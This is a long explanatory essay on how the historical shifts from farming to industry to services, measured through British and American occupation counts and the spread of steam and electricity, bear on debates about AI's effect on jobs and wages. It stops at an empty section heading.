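# What the Moves from Farm to Factory to Services Can and Cannot Tell Us About AI and Work

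## The two transitions and the claims made by comparing AI with them

Structural transformation is the long-run shift of a country's workers and output from agriculture to manufacturing to services. Nearly every rich country has gone through it. Britain went first, starting in the eighteenth century, and the United States followed and then overtook Britain as the world's richest economy. Since OpenAI launched its chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, economists, journalists and AI companies have used this history to argue about how fast artificial intelligence (AI) will change work, what will happen to the people whose work it takes over, and who will gain.

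In the first transition, people left farming and factories grew. The share of England's workers in agriculture has been falling since the sixteenth century without a sudden collapse, according to The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse* (2026). The American decline came later and was faster. About 41% of US workers farmed in 1900, 16% in 1945, 4% in 1970 and 2% in 2000, according to White House Council of Economic Advisers figures cited in QOSHE's *Every automation wave in history created more jobs than it destroyed* (2026). Cotton, one of the first British industries to use factory machinery on a large scale, grew from about 1% of national output in the early 1780s to at least 7% by 1813. The MIT Stone Center's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* (2026) attributes this growth to mechanical spinning.

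In the second transition, work moved from factories to shops, offices, hospitals, schools and other services. Factories employed about a third of American non-farm employees in the early 1950s and employ fewer than one in ten today. Machines caused only part of this decline. Carl Benedikt Frey, an economic historian at Oxford, pointed out in a World Economic Forum interview at Davos in 2026 that car-making began in Detroit, spread to other places in the West and eventually moved to countries with cheaper labour, such as China. Anyone who uses the second transition as a guide to AI therefore has to separate the work that machines took over from the work that went abroad.

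### The basic terms

A sector is defined by what an employer produces, an occupation is the kind of job a person holds, and a task is one of the activities that make up the job. An accountant at a carmaker works in the manufacturing sector but has an office occupation, and may spend the morning matching invoices and the afternoon talking a manager out of a purchase. The distinction matters because machines take over tasks, and an occupation can survive losing half of its tasks.

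Labour productivity is output per worker or per hour worked. Cotton spinning is an extreme case of its growth. In *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024), the MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson put the labour needed to spin 100 pounds of cotton at over 50,000 hours in the early 1700s and 300 hours by about 1795, a more than 160-fold rise in productivity.

The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to the owners of capital and land. If Y is national output, L the number of workers and w the average wage, labour productivity is Y/L and the labour share is wL/Y, or the wage divided by labour productivity. The labour share therefore stays constant when wages grow as fast as productivity, and halves if productivity doubles while wages stay the same.

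Displacement is the loss of work when machines take over tasks that people did. It need not mean unemployment, since a displaced spinner who takes up weaving has a job. Technologies also create tasks that people do better than machines, an effect economists call reinstatement. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025), an article in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, gives the jobs of telephone operator and software designer as examples. It defines a general-purpose technology as one that has many uses, raises productivity throughout the economy, and often brings a new method of invention. The technologies usually listed before AI are steam, electricity, and information and communications technology.

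Advanced AI means AI able to do most or all of the tasks that people now do for pay. It is close to what the industry calls artificial general intelligence (AGI), which *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* (Cole, 2026) describes as the still-theoretical point where AI reaches human-level capability in all areas. But some descriptions of AGI cover only the thinking that a human brain can do. A system could meet them without being able to cut hair or calm a crying toddler, which are among the jobs that Kishtainy gives as reasons to doubt that AI will take over every job. Much of the disagreement over history arises because one side is discussing AI as a fourth general-purpose technology and the other is discussing advanced AI.

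### Three claims inside one comparison

People who compare AI with the two transitions tend to claim that change will be slow enough to give workers and governments time to adjust, that new jobs will replace the old, or that workers will share the gains through better pay and working conditions. They often move from one of these claims to another without noticing.

Any one of these can hold without the others. Industrial Britain is the standard example of slow change and plentiful new jobs with little wage growth. The number of Britons in work rose from 4.5 million in 1760 to 12 million in 1860, by The Economist's figures, and Acemoglu and Johnson agree that there was no mass unemployment. Yet on the wage series they prefer, real wages (wages after allowing for prices) did not clearly turn upwards until well into the 1830s. Economists call this Engels' pause, and they dispute its size and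 causes. In the United States in the mid-twentieth century, by contrast, jobs moved between industries and occupations at times more than twice as fast as they do now, and wages rose.

Output per worker can rise while pay does not. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gives the example of a shop that replaces four cashiers with four checkout kiosks and one employee to watch over them. Output per worker goes up, and three people lose their jobs. Acemoglu and Johnson describe the general point as a gap between average and marginal productivity. Average productivity is total output divided by the number of workers. Marginal productivity is what one more worker would add, and it determines how many people an employer wants to hire and at what wage.

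Economists often assume that output per worker and the marginal product of labour move together, because they do in the most common textbook model, the Cobb–Douglas function. In this model, Y = A·K^a·L^b, where Y is output, A is the state of technology, K is capital, L is labour and a + b = 1. The marginal product of labour is b times Y/L, so if b is constant, a 10% rise in output per worker raises the marginal product by 10%. Automation hands tasks from people to machines, which in this model amounts to lowering b. In an invented example, output per worker is 100 and b is 0.6, so the marginal product is 60. New machines raise output per worker to 120 but lower b to 0.45, so the marginal product falls to 54. Output per worker has risen by 20%, but the wage that an employer has reason to pay has fallen by 10%.

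Wages do not have to fall, however. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that new tasks for people can raise marginal productivity again, as can extra hiring in other parts of the economy that the cheaper product helps to expand. They add that pay also depends on politics. Fewer than one in ten British men could vote before 1832, and workers had no legal right to bargain together, so even a technology that raised the value of their labour might not have raised their pay.

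Tawil's map of the debate separates two disputes. One is about how soon AI will be able to do most work tasks and how quickly firms will adopt it, and the other is about how strongly AI will create jobs. Tawil places Acemoglu among those who expect slow change, but Acemoglu doubts that workers will share the gains unless firms and governments choose a different path for the technology.

### Reassurance, warning, and a case outside the record

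The Economist took the reassuring view in May 2026 that new technologies have never spread fast enough to make large numbers of people unemployed for a long time. It cites the economist Robert Gordon's finding that income per person in the world's leading economy has not grown by more than about 2.5% a year since 1300, and infers that this slow growth also kept job destruction slow. It concedes that wages grew slowly in industrial Britain, but says they grew no more slowly than in the half-century before, and it blames war and tariffs on grain for the high cost of living. It quotes the economic historian Nicholas Crafts as saying that the Industrial Revolution is "not a template" for technology that raises productivity at the expense of labour's share of income.

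Others make the case more bluntly. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, Schlott (2026) called history "a helpful guide" and argued from it that technology makes lives better. *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI* (2025), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, another Washington think tank, dismissed talk of a new Engels' pause as a misreading. Bank of America's economists used the often-cited figure that 60% of today's jobs did not exist in 1940 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *BofA throws cold water on AI apocalypse panic*). Whatever its merits, that figure is only about whether new jobs replace old ones, not whether they pay well.

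The Economist says that mass unemployment from AI would be unprecedented, but does not rule it out. The early signs it lists are American income per person growing faster than Gordon's 2.5%, profits jumping while real wages stay weak, and heavy job losses across many industries at once. These signs make its position testable, unlike those of most of its allies. *Prepare for an AI jobs apocalypse* (2026), a leader from the same month, found only "some solace" in the past.

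Acemoglu and Johnson read the same British decades as a warning. They argue against what they call the productivity bandwagon, the belief that any rise in total productivity eventually raises wages. Their main evidence is the handloom weavers, whose real wages more than halved between 1806 and 1820 as power looms spread. Acemoglu and Johnson disagree with The Economist less than the tone on either side suggests. Both accept that total employment grew, but they disagree about which prices to use when measuring wages and how much weight to give to things that wages leave out, such as the weavers' loss of control over their own hours.

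Frey estimates that the benefits of the factory system took around seven decades to reach the wider population. He also doubts that automation alone would make a country rich. If people had done nothing but automate since 1800, he argues, they would have productive farms and cheap textiles but no vaccines, aeroplanes or computers. On this view, AI would bring weak job growth and modest productivity growth if firms used it only to cut costs, but it would bring jobs as well if it opened new industries. Frey calls this a choice, and he hopes that democracies will correct course faster than unreformed Britain did.

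Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, thinks past transitions would be no guide to the effects of advanced AI. The Wall Street Journal interviewed him in June 2026, along with fellow economists David Autor of MIT and Martha Gimbel of the Yale Budget Lab, for *Is an AI Jobs Apocalypse Coming?* Korinek has written that if the quest for AGI succeeds, the result will not be another Industrial Revolution that rewards workers in the end. He thinks it is possible that "labor itself becomes optional for the economy". Every earlier machine left people something to do that it could not, such as feeding it or mending it, and displaced workers moved into that work. AI that could do this work too would leave them nowhere to move. The economist David Ricardo made a similar argument in a letter of 1821, writing that machinery able to do all the work of labour would leave no demand for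 labour.

Korinek also said that societies had decades to adapt to steam, electricity and computers but may have a few years to adapt to AI. He was speaking on the release of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), a statement he helped to organise, which warns of a transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution, but unfolding over a vastly shorter time frame". According to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026), sixteen Nobel laureates signed it at the start, and the list had close to 2,000 names two days later. Acemoglu was among the signatories, so the people who draw a warning from history overlap with those who think history is no longer a guide.

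There are two reasons to be cautious about this position. Korinek is on leave from his university to lead research at Anthropic, which sells AI and so has an interest in making it sound momentous. He also concedes, as Cole reports, that AI's effects do not yet appear in the large economic statistics. His case rests on where the technology is going, so the absence of an effect so far neither confirms nor refutes it.

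### What a few past cases can establish

Arguments from precedent have few precedents to draw on. Suppose each new general-purpose technology had a one-in-three chance of causing lasting mass unemployment. There would still be about a 30% chance that three of them would all avoid it (2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 8/27), so three cases without lasting mass unemployment are weak evidence that the danger is small. Counting years since 1300 helps less than it seems to, because the years come from a handful of leading economies, each of which grew out of the last.

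Ricardo's career shows the risk of generalising from one case. When machines took over cotton spinning in the late eighteenth century, cheap yarn created so much work for weavers that many former spinners took up the loom. Many economists of the day concluded from this that machinery would be painless everywhere, and Ricardo told the House of Commons in 1819 that it did not lessen the demand for labour. Then he saw machines displace the weavers too, and in 1821 he added a chapter to his *Principles* withdrawing the claim. Acemoglu and Johnson believe that the weavers' distress changed his mind, though they admit that nobody has found the moment when it happened. The mechanisation of spinning and of weaving took place in the same industry and country, a generation apart, but had opposite effects on the demand for weavers.

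A single past case can disprove a universal rule, as the weavers' experience disproves the rule that higher productivity always raises the pay of the workers concerned. A case can also prove that something is possible, as Britain's history proves that employment can grow for a century alongside heavy automation. Most usefully, it can expose a mechanism, such as the extra demand that cheap yarn created for weaving, and economists can then ask whether AI sets off the same mechanism. But a past case cannot show how likely an outcome is, and it cannot set a limit on the effects of a technology that breaks the conditions behind the old pattern. Finding out whether advanced AI would break those conditions requires studying AI itself.

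The earlier transitions also took place under different institutions. The Financial Times' 2026 column *Why are we still arguing about the industrial revolution?* points out that industrial Britain had no universal suffrage, legal trade unions or modern welfare state, and questions whether wage data from that era can predict anything about this one. This difference weakens the pessimistic analogy with AI as much as the optimistic one.

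Differences like these are the reason to weigh each kind of evidence separately. A census of occupations measures how fast work shifted, but not pay. Estimates of real wages help show who gained, but they depend heavily on the choice of price index. Lists of new job titles are evidence of new work, but not of who got it. Economic models can be applied to an AI that has no precedent, but their results depend on the modeller's assumptions. Gimbel has recommended novels of the period, such as Elizabeth Gaskell's *North and South*, for a sense of how change felt to the people living through it.

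The Financial Times column gives an example of a loss that does not show up in total employment, drawn from the historian Benjamin Schneider's study of Britain's hand-spinners, most of them women. In a little more than fifty years, machines eliminated an occupation that had employed nearly one in six women and children. New jobs did appear, but often for other people, and many of the women found only seasonal farm work or none. The total number of Britons in work grew over the same period.

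## Occupation counts in Britain and the United States

The most direct evidence on the two transitions is a count of how many people did each kind of work. Historians can use the shares of men who farmed in 1700 and in 1800, for example, to measure the speed of the change without knowing what caused it. Such counts exist for England and Wales from 1381 and for the United States from 1880. The American counts roughly fit the familiar story in which people left farms for factories and then factories for offices, but the English counts do not.

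### How the Cambridge historians counted

Tony Wrigley and Leigh Shaw-Taylor, two Cambridge historians, founded a project in the early 2000s to reconstruct British occupations from 1379 to 1911. Shaw-Taylor describes its sources, which change with the period, in *The occupational structure of Britain c.1379-1911* (2026). For 1381, their colleague Richard Smith used that year's poll tax returns, because collectors in some towns and villages consistently recorded men's occupations. The project used wills and probate inventories (lists of the goods of people who had recently died) for 1601 to 1801, baptism registers for about 1817, and the census from 1841. It has no reliable estimates yet for the years between 1381 and 1601.

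Historians can use baptism registers to count occupations because clergy recorded the father's work, in some places long before the law first required it in 1813. Shaw-Taylor's *Was the economy backward before the Industrial Revolution?* gives the example of Newcastle All Saints, where the registers for 1713 to 1716 contain 139 different occupations. The most common was waterman, with 933 baptisms, and these men probably rowed coal out to ships. In Shillington, a Bedfordshire village, the registers for 1701 to 1705 contain only 13 occupations, and 86% of the fathers worked in farming. One weakness of the method is that it counts a man with four children four times and leaves out bachelors. But the registers give results very similar to those of the 1841 census, so the distortion is probably small.

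Wills are harder to use. The project has over a million observations from them, but rich people left wills far more often than poor people did. Shaw-Taylor's *How important was agriculture before and during the Industrial Revolution?* reports that farmers were 20 times more likely than labourers to appear in these records. Taken at face value, the wills would suggest that the country had many farmers and hardly any labourers.

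Sebastian Keibek solved this problem in a Cambridge doctoral thesis by comparing wills with baptism registers in the places that had both. In an invented example, a parish's registers list 20 farmers and 60 labourers, while its wills list 20 farmers and 3 labourers. Each labourer's will therefore counts as 20 labourers, and each farmer's will as one farmer. If a similar parish has only wills, 10 from farmers and 2 from labourers, the corrected count is 10 farmers and 40 labourers, which lowers the farmers' share from 83% to 20%.

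The correction assumes that the gap in will-making between occupations was much the same in parishes with and without registers. For the seventeenth century, it also assumes that the gap changed little over time, because hardly any registers from before 1700 record occupations. The estimates for the early 1600s are therefore less reliable than those for 1817 or 1851.

These are the resulting shares of adult men in England and Wales, from Shaw-Taylor's figures:

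| Year | Farming | Services |
|---|---|---|
| 1381 | 78% | about 4% |
| 1601 | 64% | 7.5% |
| 1701 | 47% | 11.6% |
| 1761 | 43% | 14.6% |
| 1801 | close to the 1761 level | 15.2% |
| 1851 | 28% | about 22% |
| 1901 | – | 36% |
| 1911 | 11% | – |

The long decline that The Economist described was uneven. Farming's share fell 17 percentage points in the seventeenth century, but only 4 points in the sixty years to 1761. It hardly fell in the next half-century, when the first cotton factories were going up. The decline resumed in the second quarter of the nineteenth century.

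Farming's share of workers can fall without people leaving the land. England and Wales had 1.7 times as many agricultural workers in 1851 as in 1600, even though farming's share of men had more than halved. The population grew, and most of the additional workers took jobs outside farming.

Farmers also learned to feed more people. In 1597 and 1598, when about 64% of men in England farmed, famine killed between 1% and 2% of the population. In the 1690s, when close to 47% did, terrible weather ruined harvests across north-western Europe. About a tenth of the people of Scotland and France died, but apparently nobody starved in England. Of the other countries compared, only the Netherlands moved out of farming so early. Germany reached England's 1650 level only in 1850, and France around 1870.

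### Industry before factories, and services ahead of industry

Shaw-Taylor and Keibek found that men's move from farms into industry was almost complete two generations before the Industrial Revolution began, although historians had long assumed that the Industrial Revolution caused it. The share of men working in manufacturing and construction roughly doubled between 1381 and 1600 and kept growing throughout the seventeenth century. Manufacturing's share then rose only very slightly across the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

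Shaw-Taylor explains this by distinguishing two ways of industrialising. Seventeenth-century weavers and metalworkers used simple tools, so making more cloth or nails took more people. After about 1750 an increasing part of industry used machines that raised output per worker quickly, so production could grow without a larger share of the workforce. Earlier economic historians, such as Nicholas Crafts, assumed that industry's workforce had grown much faster in these decades than the new figures show. If fewer workers joined, output per worker must have grown faster than they estimated. On the new figures, which include rough estimates for women, labour productivity in manufacturing grew twice as fast as Crafts had calculated.

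An observer in 1800 with only the national occupation shares would have seen almost no movement for forty years, during the Industrial Revolution. Stable shares today are therefore weak evidence that a technology such as AI is having little effect. A large shift in shares also need not come from new technology, since one took place in the seventeenth century with almost no new machinery.

The national figures also conceal upheaval in particular places. Almost every county industrialised in the seventeenth century, and by 1700 Norfolk, with its worsted cloth, was the most industrial of all. Its textile trade collapsed in the following decades. Between 1761 and 1817 most counties lost industrial share, while Lancashire and the Birmingham area gained it. Shaw-Taylor attributes much of the difference to coal, and thinks that so large and rapid a change in a country's economic geography had probably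 never happened anywhere before. (Devon seems to have bucked the trend, but German bombers burnt most of its probate records in Exeter in 1942, and Shaw-Taylor advises ignoring its figures.)

Shaw-Taylor finds in *The growth of the service sector* that between 1750 and 1850 men's work shifted mainly from farming into services rather than industry. Transport workers rose from 2% of men in 1601 to 7.2% in 1851. Over the same period, shopkeepers and merchants rose from 1.5% to 4.7%, and a mixed group of professionals, servants, teachers and innkeepers rose from 4.1% to 10.2%. Part of the reason is that cotton mills in Lancashire could supply the whole country, but people had to carry the cloth to every town and sell it there.

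Most of the shift into services took place after 1800. Services barely grew as a share of employment between 1761 and 1801, for reasons that remain unclear. Still, among British men, work in services grew alongside the factories and depended on them, rather than following them as in the usual sequence from farm to factory to services. The British case therefore gives little support to the expectation that AI will push workers out of one sector and into the next.

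In his 2026 summary, Shaw-Taylor announced an overview article and a book with the Japanese historian Osamu Saito, due in 2027, that will compare 16 countries. The project team has also collected many records for 1415 to 1596, which may show when the early decline in farming happened.

### American shares since 1880

The American count begins in 1880, when the country was already industrialising. *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market* (Deming, Ong and Summers, 2024) combines the US census from 1880 to 2000 with later government household surveys, and sorts workers aged 18 to 64 into six broad groups. The groups have to be broad because so many job titles have appeared or disappeared. In *To predict the future of work with AI, study the past*, published in the newsletter Forked Lightning, David Deming notes that the 1880 census had no software engineers and that today's statistics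 have no canalmen, hucksters or sextons.

Farmers and farm labourers made up more than 40% of American workers in 1880, 6% in 1960 and about 3% in 1970. The share in blue-collar work, which includes construction, transport and repair as well as factory production, stayed close to 40% until 1960, then fell to about 30% by 1980 and 20% by 2010. The share in professional occupations, including managers, engineers, teachers and doctors, grew from under 10% in 1880 to about 45% in 2024.

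Farming's share of workers in 1900 is uncertain. Deming and colleagues found that it fell by nearly 8 percentage points between 1880 and 1900, which would leave it at about 33%. The White House figures give 41% for 1900, and the introduction to the Deming paper gives 40% at the start of the century. Restricting the sample to ages 18 to 64 may account for some of the gap, since farms employed many children and old people. The estimated speed of the early decline therefore depends on the count.

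The timing of the blue-collar decline fits the explanation that machines caused it. Blue-collar work shrank most from 1970 to the early 2000s, when output per hour grew faster in manufacturing than in the rest of the economy. In the 1950s and 1960s, when blue-collar work was more stable, manufacturing had no such lead. However, trade could produce a similar pattern. If firms moved their least productive work abroad, average productivity in the remaining American factories would rise without any new machines.

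Deming and colleagues tracked five kinds of low-paid service job: health support (which includes home aides), food preparation and serving, cleaning, protective services such as guarding, and personal care such as hairdressing and childcare. These jobs grew quickly in the 1990s and 2000s and replaced many of the lost factory jobs, which had often been unionised and better paid. As a result, employment polarised, growing in the best-paid and worst-paid occupations and shrinking in between.

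Growth in these service jobs stalled in the early 2010s. The pandemic then cut food service and personal care employment sharply, and by 2024 both had only partly recovered. Except in health support, employment in the five kinds of service job is now close to its level of twenty years ago. Between 2016 and 2022, low-paid and middle-paid occupations each lost about 2 points of employment share, while high-paid occupations gained slightly more than 4. Deming and colleagues attribute the decline in low-paid work more to rising wages for low-paid workers than to automation. They add that higher wages could in turn encourage employers to automate, as with self-service checkouts. Displaced workers can now rely less on growth in low-paid service jobs to provide them with work.

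### Steady points and steady proportions

Deming and colleagues describe the fall in farming both as a loss of 4 percentage points a decade and as a loss of 20 to 25% a decade, but these rates imply different paths. Starting from 40%, a share that loses 4 points every decade falls to 36%, 32% and 28%, and reaches zero after a century. If it instead loses a fifth of itself every decade, it falls to 32%, 26% and 20%, losing fewer points each time and never reaching zero.

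Farming's share fell by a roughly steady number of points each decade, while its proportional loss rose from about 10% a decade in the late nineteenth century to around 40% in the mid-twentieth. The fall from 41% in 1880 to 6% in 1960 averages 4.4 points a decade, or a proportional loss of 21% a decade, so the end points alone fit either a steady loss in points or a steady proportional loss. The years in between fit the steady loss in points better. The share fell nearly 8 points between 1880 and 1900, or 4 a decade, whereas losing a fifth each decade would have meant a fall of almost 15. Between 1940 and 1970 it fell more than 13 points, or a little over 4 a decade.

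The blue-collar share instead fell by a steady proportion, about 13% a decade. It went from 40% to 30% in the two decades after 1960 and from 30% to 20% in the next three, so it lost fewer percentage points per decade in the later period.

The choice of measure changes how alarming a decline looks. The fall in percentage points shows what share of all workers the rest of the economy has to find work for. The proportional loss is a better guide to the danger for people in an occupation or hoping to enter it. Farm labouring lost about one job in ten in the 1890s and around four in ten in the 1950s, though the rest of the economy had no larger a share of workers to absorb in the later decade.

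The distinction between percentage points and proportions also applies to the office jobs most often mentioned in connection with AI. Office and administrative support lost 12% of its share of employment in the 2000s and a further 22% between 2012 and 2022. Deming and colleagues judge that this does not quite match the earlier declines in farming and blue-collar work. The decline is smaller in percentage points, because office work was never 40% of employment, but the 22% proportional decline is already within the range they give for farming and slightly above the 20% a decade they give for production jobs.

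### The churn index

To compare whole periods, Deming and colleagues combined the changes in all occupations into a single number, which they call churn. They divided workers into 20 occupation groups and added up the changes in each group's share of employment over a decade, counting decreases as positive amounts. The formula is churn = Σ|s₁ − s₀|, where s₀ and s₁ are a group's shares at the start and end of the decade and Σ means the sum over all groups.

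Between 2012 and 2022, for example, sales occupations fell from 10.8% to 9.1% of employment, and business occupations rose from 4.4% to 5.8%. These changes add 1.7 and 1.4 points to churn, or 3.1 points together, and the other 18 groups add their own changes.

Churn counts every shift twice, because shares add up to 100% and whatever some groups lose, others must gain. If the share of employment in sales falls by 1.7 points, other groups must gain 1.7 points between them, perhaps 1.4 in business and 0.3 elsewhere. Churn is then 3.4 points, although only 1.7 points of employment moved. Deming and colleagues give an extreme example but do not point out the double counting. Of 100 occupations, 50 start with 0.5% of workers each and 50 with 1.5%, and the two halves then swap shares. Every occupation changes by one point, so churn is 100 points, or 1, but only 50 points of employment have moved.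 The double counting does not affect comparisons between periods, but the share of jobs that shifted is half of churn.

On this measure, 1940 to 1970 was the most volatile period since 1880. Farm jobs were still disappearing, clerical and professional work was growing fast, and transport jobs fell from 15% of employment to 8% as Americans switched from railways to cars. The years from 1990 to 2017 were the calmest. Churn between 1880 and 1900 exceeded that of any decade in the computer age, but this result is shaky because the paper had no data for 1890 and so compared a change over twenty years with changes over ten, as it acknowledges.

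Warnings about automation were loud in the 2010s, even though the mix of occupations was changing slowly. In 2013 Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation in the next ten to twenty years. Deming cites the 22 million jobs that the economy added over the following 11 years as evidence against this estimate. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because total employment can grow while particular jobs disappear. The low churn of those years is better evidence, since job losses on the scale Frey and Osborne had in mind would almost certainly have changed occupations' shares of employment.

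The ranking also depends on the end date. Churn from 2010 to 2019 was lower than in almost any decade since the 1880s, but churn from 2010 to 2022 was higher than in any period since the 1970s. Some of the jump comes from the method, because a longer window gives shares more time to drift. The pandemic probably explains much of the rest. Chatbots explain almost none of it, since ChatGPT came out only at the end of the period, though Deming and colleagues suspect that older forms of AI helped online shops take business from ordinary ones. Deming, Ong and Summers (2025), in *Technological Disruption in the Labor Market*, reissued the analysis without extending the data, so their index cannot show whether the faster pace lasted.

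The vertical axis of Deming and colleagues' churn chart stops at 0.25. Halving that figure shows that net shifts between the 20 groups did not exceed an eighth of all employment in any period on the chart. They infer from the record that any disruption from AI will also "unfold over many decades", but the counts alone do not prove this. Shares may have moved slowly because electricity and tractors took decades to spread, or because few people change occupation in mid-career and employers are slow to reorganise. Only the second reason would also slow the shifts caused by a technology that spread much faster.

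### What net shares leave out

All these figures are net changes. They compare the workforce at two dates and do not follow individual workers between them. An occupation can shrink because older workers retire and young people choose other work, or because employers dismiss people in mid-career. These are very different experiences for the workers, but if the numbers are the same, the occupation's share falls by the same amount.

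Occupation counts don't show moves within a category, so coarser categories make any period look calmer. Blue-collar work stayed near 40% of American employment for eighty years, even though railway jobs were vanishing and construction and repair jobs were multiplying in the later part of that time. The churn index, which uses 20 groups, picks up some of this movement but misses a railwayman who became a lorry driver, because both jobs belong to transport.

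Neither set of shares shows how far people had to move. Deming and colleagues note that Americans who left farming between 1880 and 1900 usually moved to a city as well, a disruption that the churn measure does not count. The English county figures give some idea of this movement, since population grew quickly in the industrial counties and London and much more slowly in the counties that were losing their industry.

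Some apparent shifts involve no change of job. Suppose that 40 of 100 workers farm, and 20 women who had worked unpaid at home then take office jobs. Farming's share drops from 40% to 33%, though no farmer has left. Women entered paid work in large numbers in the mid-twentieth century, so some of the record churn of 1940 to 1970 must have come about this way. The early American data are particularly poor on this point. According to the Historical Statistics of the United States, occupation data from before 1940 undercount married women and young people who worked. Meyer (2009) found that changing census practice greatly affected which married women, teenagers and American Indians had a recorded occupation.

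The British gap is worse, because before 1851 the Cambridge series covers only men. In Darlington in the 1710s, for example, some 23% of men worked in textiles, but Shaw-Taylor thinks the town's spinners, who were women and do not appear in the registers, probably outnumbered its weavers. He told About Manchester, a regional news site, that between 60% and 80% of adult women probably worked in 1760, against 43% in 1851, and that the earlier level did not return until the 1980s. If that estimate is right, the half-century in which men's shares barely moved fell within one of the largest declines in women's employment on record. The 1760 estimate is rough, but even its lower end implies a drop of 17 percentage points.

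Work can also change greatly while the job title stays the same. Occupation counts put an American farmer who walked behind a horse in 1880 in the same category as one who drove a tractor in 1960. The reverse also happens, as when a firm promotes its office supervisors to "managers" without changing their duties. Deming and colleagues suspect that this explains some of the growth in management jobs.

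Finally, shares for the whole workforce do not show which workers were affected by the change. According to the American Institute for Boys and Men, the share of American men in production work fell from 20% in 1968 to 7% in 2024, while the share in computing and mathematical jobs rose from almost zero to about 7%. *Technology and Labor Markets* (Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) examines nearly two centuries of American innovation and finds that it tended to favour better-educated, better-paid and more female occupations. The paper's model predicts that AI will do the opposite. But occupation figures cannot show whether the men who left production work moved into the growing occupations or whether a younger, better-educated generation filled those jobs.

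## Records of how fast technologies spread

Occupation counts cannot show whether workers left farms and factories slowly because machines spread slowly or because people and employers take time to change. Records of how the machines spread help answer this question. Steam took about eighty years to go from a good working engine to its largest effect on British growth, and electricity took about forty years in American industry. The causes of these delays are a better guide to AI than their length, because only some of the causes apply to software.

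### Steam

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) found that steam did not match water as a source of power in Britain until 1830. By then the country had about 160,000 steam horsepower, which The Economist compares to a thousand modern cars. Even in 1870, mining and cotton used almost half of all steam power, and farms used hardly any.

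Steam was slow to replace water power mainly because of cost. A waterwheel needed no fuel, while early engines burned a lot of coal. The engines in use before Watt's needed about 30 pounds of coal to do work that his did with 12.5. High-pressure engines cut this to 5 pounds by the middle of the nineteenth century and 2 pounds by the early twentieth. In the United States, steam became cheaper than water for manufacturers in most places only in the 1850s.

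High-pressure steam also depended on other inventions, above all better boilers. Cornish tin mines used high-pressure engines early in the nineteenth century because coal was very expensive there. Textile mills had no reason to follow until the Lancashire boiler appeared in the early 1840s. Engineers then pushed pressures higher, especially after 1850, when physicists' theory of heat explained why this saved fuel.

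Crafts estimated how much the falling cost of steam power added to British economic growth. A horsepower cost £7.90 a year in 1870 and £4.00 in 1910, both in 1900 prices. Multiplying the £3.90 saving by the 9.66 million horsepower in use in 1910 gives £37.7 million, or 1.84% of national output. Over forty years, that is about 0.05 percentage points of growth a year. Including the railways and the growth in the number of engines makes steam's contribution larger, but it still peaked only in the third quarter of the nineteenth century. Computers and telecommunications added 0.68 points a year to American productivity growth between 1974 and 1990, more than steam added to British growth in any period. The steam estimates leave out indirect benefits, such as the growth of factory towns. Crafts thinks including these would make the late peak sharper.

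Railways were the exception and spread quickly. The first major line opened in 1830, the main routes were in place by the early 1850s, and by 1855 the railways' capital was worth 30% of a year's national output. Railway companies built track and engines together as a new system, so they did not have to decide, as mill owners did, whether to scrap a working waterwheel.

### Threshing engines and tractors

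Farmers were slower still. Inventors had built steam-powered threshing machines by the early 1800s, but American farmers only began using steam traction engines to thresh in the 1860s, according to Deming and colleagues. The engines raised threshing productivity more than a hundredfold, yet they took another half-century to spread. Threshing was also only one farm job, and steam engines were too heavy for most field work.

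Mechanising the rest of farm work required the internal combustion engine, which American tractor companies adopted in the late 1910s and early 1920s. The 1920 census counted about 246,000 tractors on some 6.4 million farms. By 1940 there were about 1.6 million, or only one for every four farms. The first tractors could plough but could not weed between rows of growing maize or cotton, a problem manufacturers solved only in the mid-1920s. Farmers could also grow feed for their horses, but they needed cash for a tractor and its fuel, and many lacked it in the 1920s and 1930s. American farm work saw its steepest proportional fall in the middle of the century, when tractors had become common.

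### Electricity and the redesign of the factory

Thomas Edison invented the incandescent light bulb in 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881. But only 3% of American homes had electric lighting in 1899, as Deming and colleagues report. A thoughtful observer in 1900 would have seen little sign that electricity was making business more efficient, according to an article on the history site HNN about the economic historian Paul David's work. Around 1920, electricity still drove only about half of American factory capacity.

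David's *Computer And Dynamo* compares the computer with the dynamo, the machine that generates electric current, to explain why measured productivity grew so slowly in the late twentieth century while computers were spreading so quickly. The comparison rests on how factories used power. A steam factory had one large engine that turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion from the shafts to the machines. Owners therefore stacked the machines on several floors around the engine, and the speed of the belts set the pace of the work.

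Factory owners adopted electricity in stages. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, dates the change from 1880 to 1930. At first, many owners used group drive, in which an electric motor turned a section of shafting that drove a group of machines. This saved some energy but kept most of the old layout. Later, under unit drive, each machine had its own motor. Owners could then do without shafts, use single-storey buildings, and arrange machines in the order the work passed through them. Managers could also stop one department for changes without stopping the rest.

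David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, blame the delay mostly on old factories that still worked and were not worth tearing down just for a better layout. Electricity from large power stations also did not become much cheaper until after 1914 to 1917. When investment boomed in the 1920s, firms built new plants around unit drive, and electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929.

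Productivity rose as factories switched to electric motors. Manufacturing output relative to the labour and capital used had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades, but it grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 groups of industries. David and Wright credit changes in the labour market as well as electricity. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial workers' hourly wages, adjusted for prices, were 50 to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade before. Employers became choosier about whom they hired, and workers changed jobs less often. The new factories needed steady workers, so it is hard to separate the effects of the motors from those of the labour market.

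### The productivity J-curve

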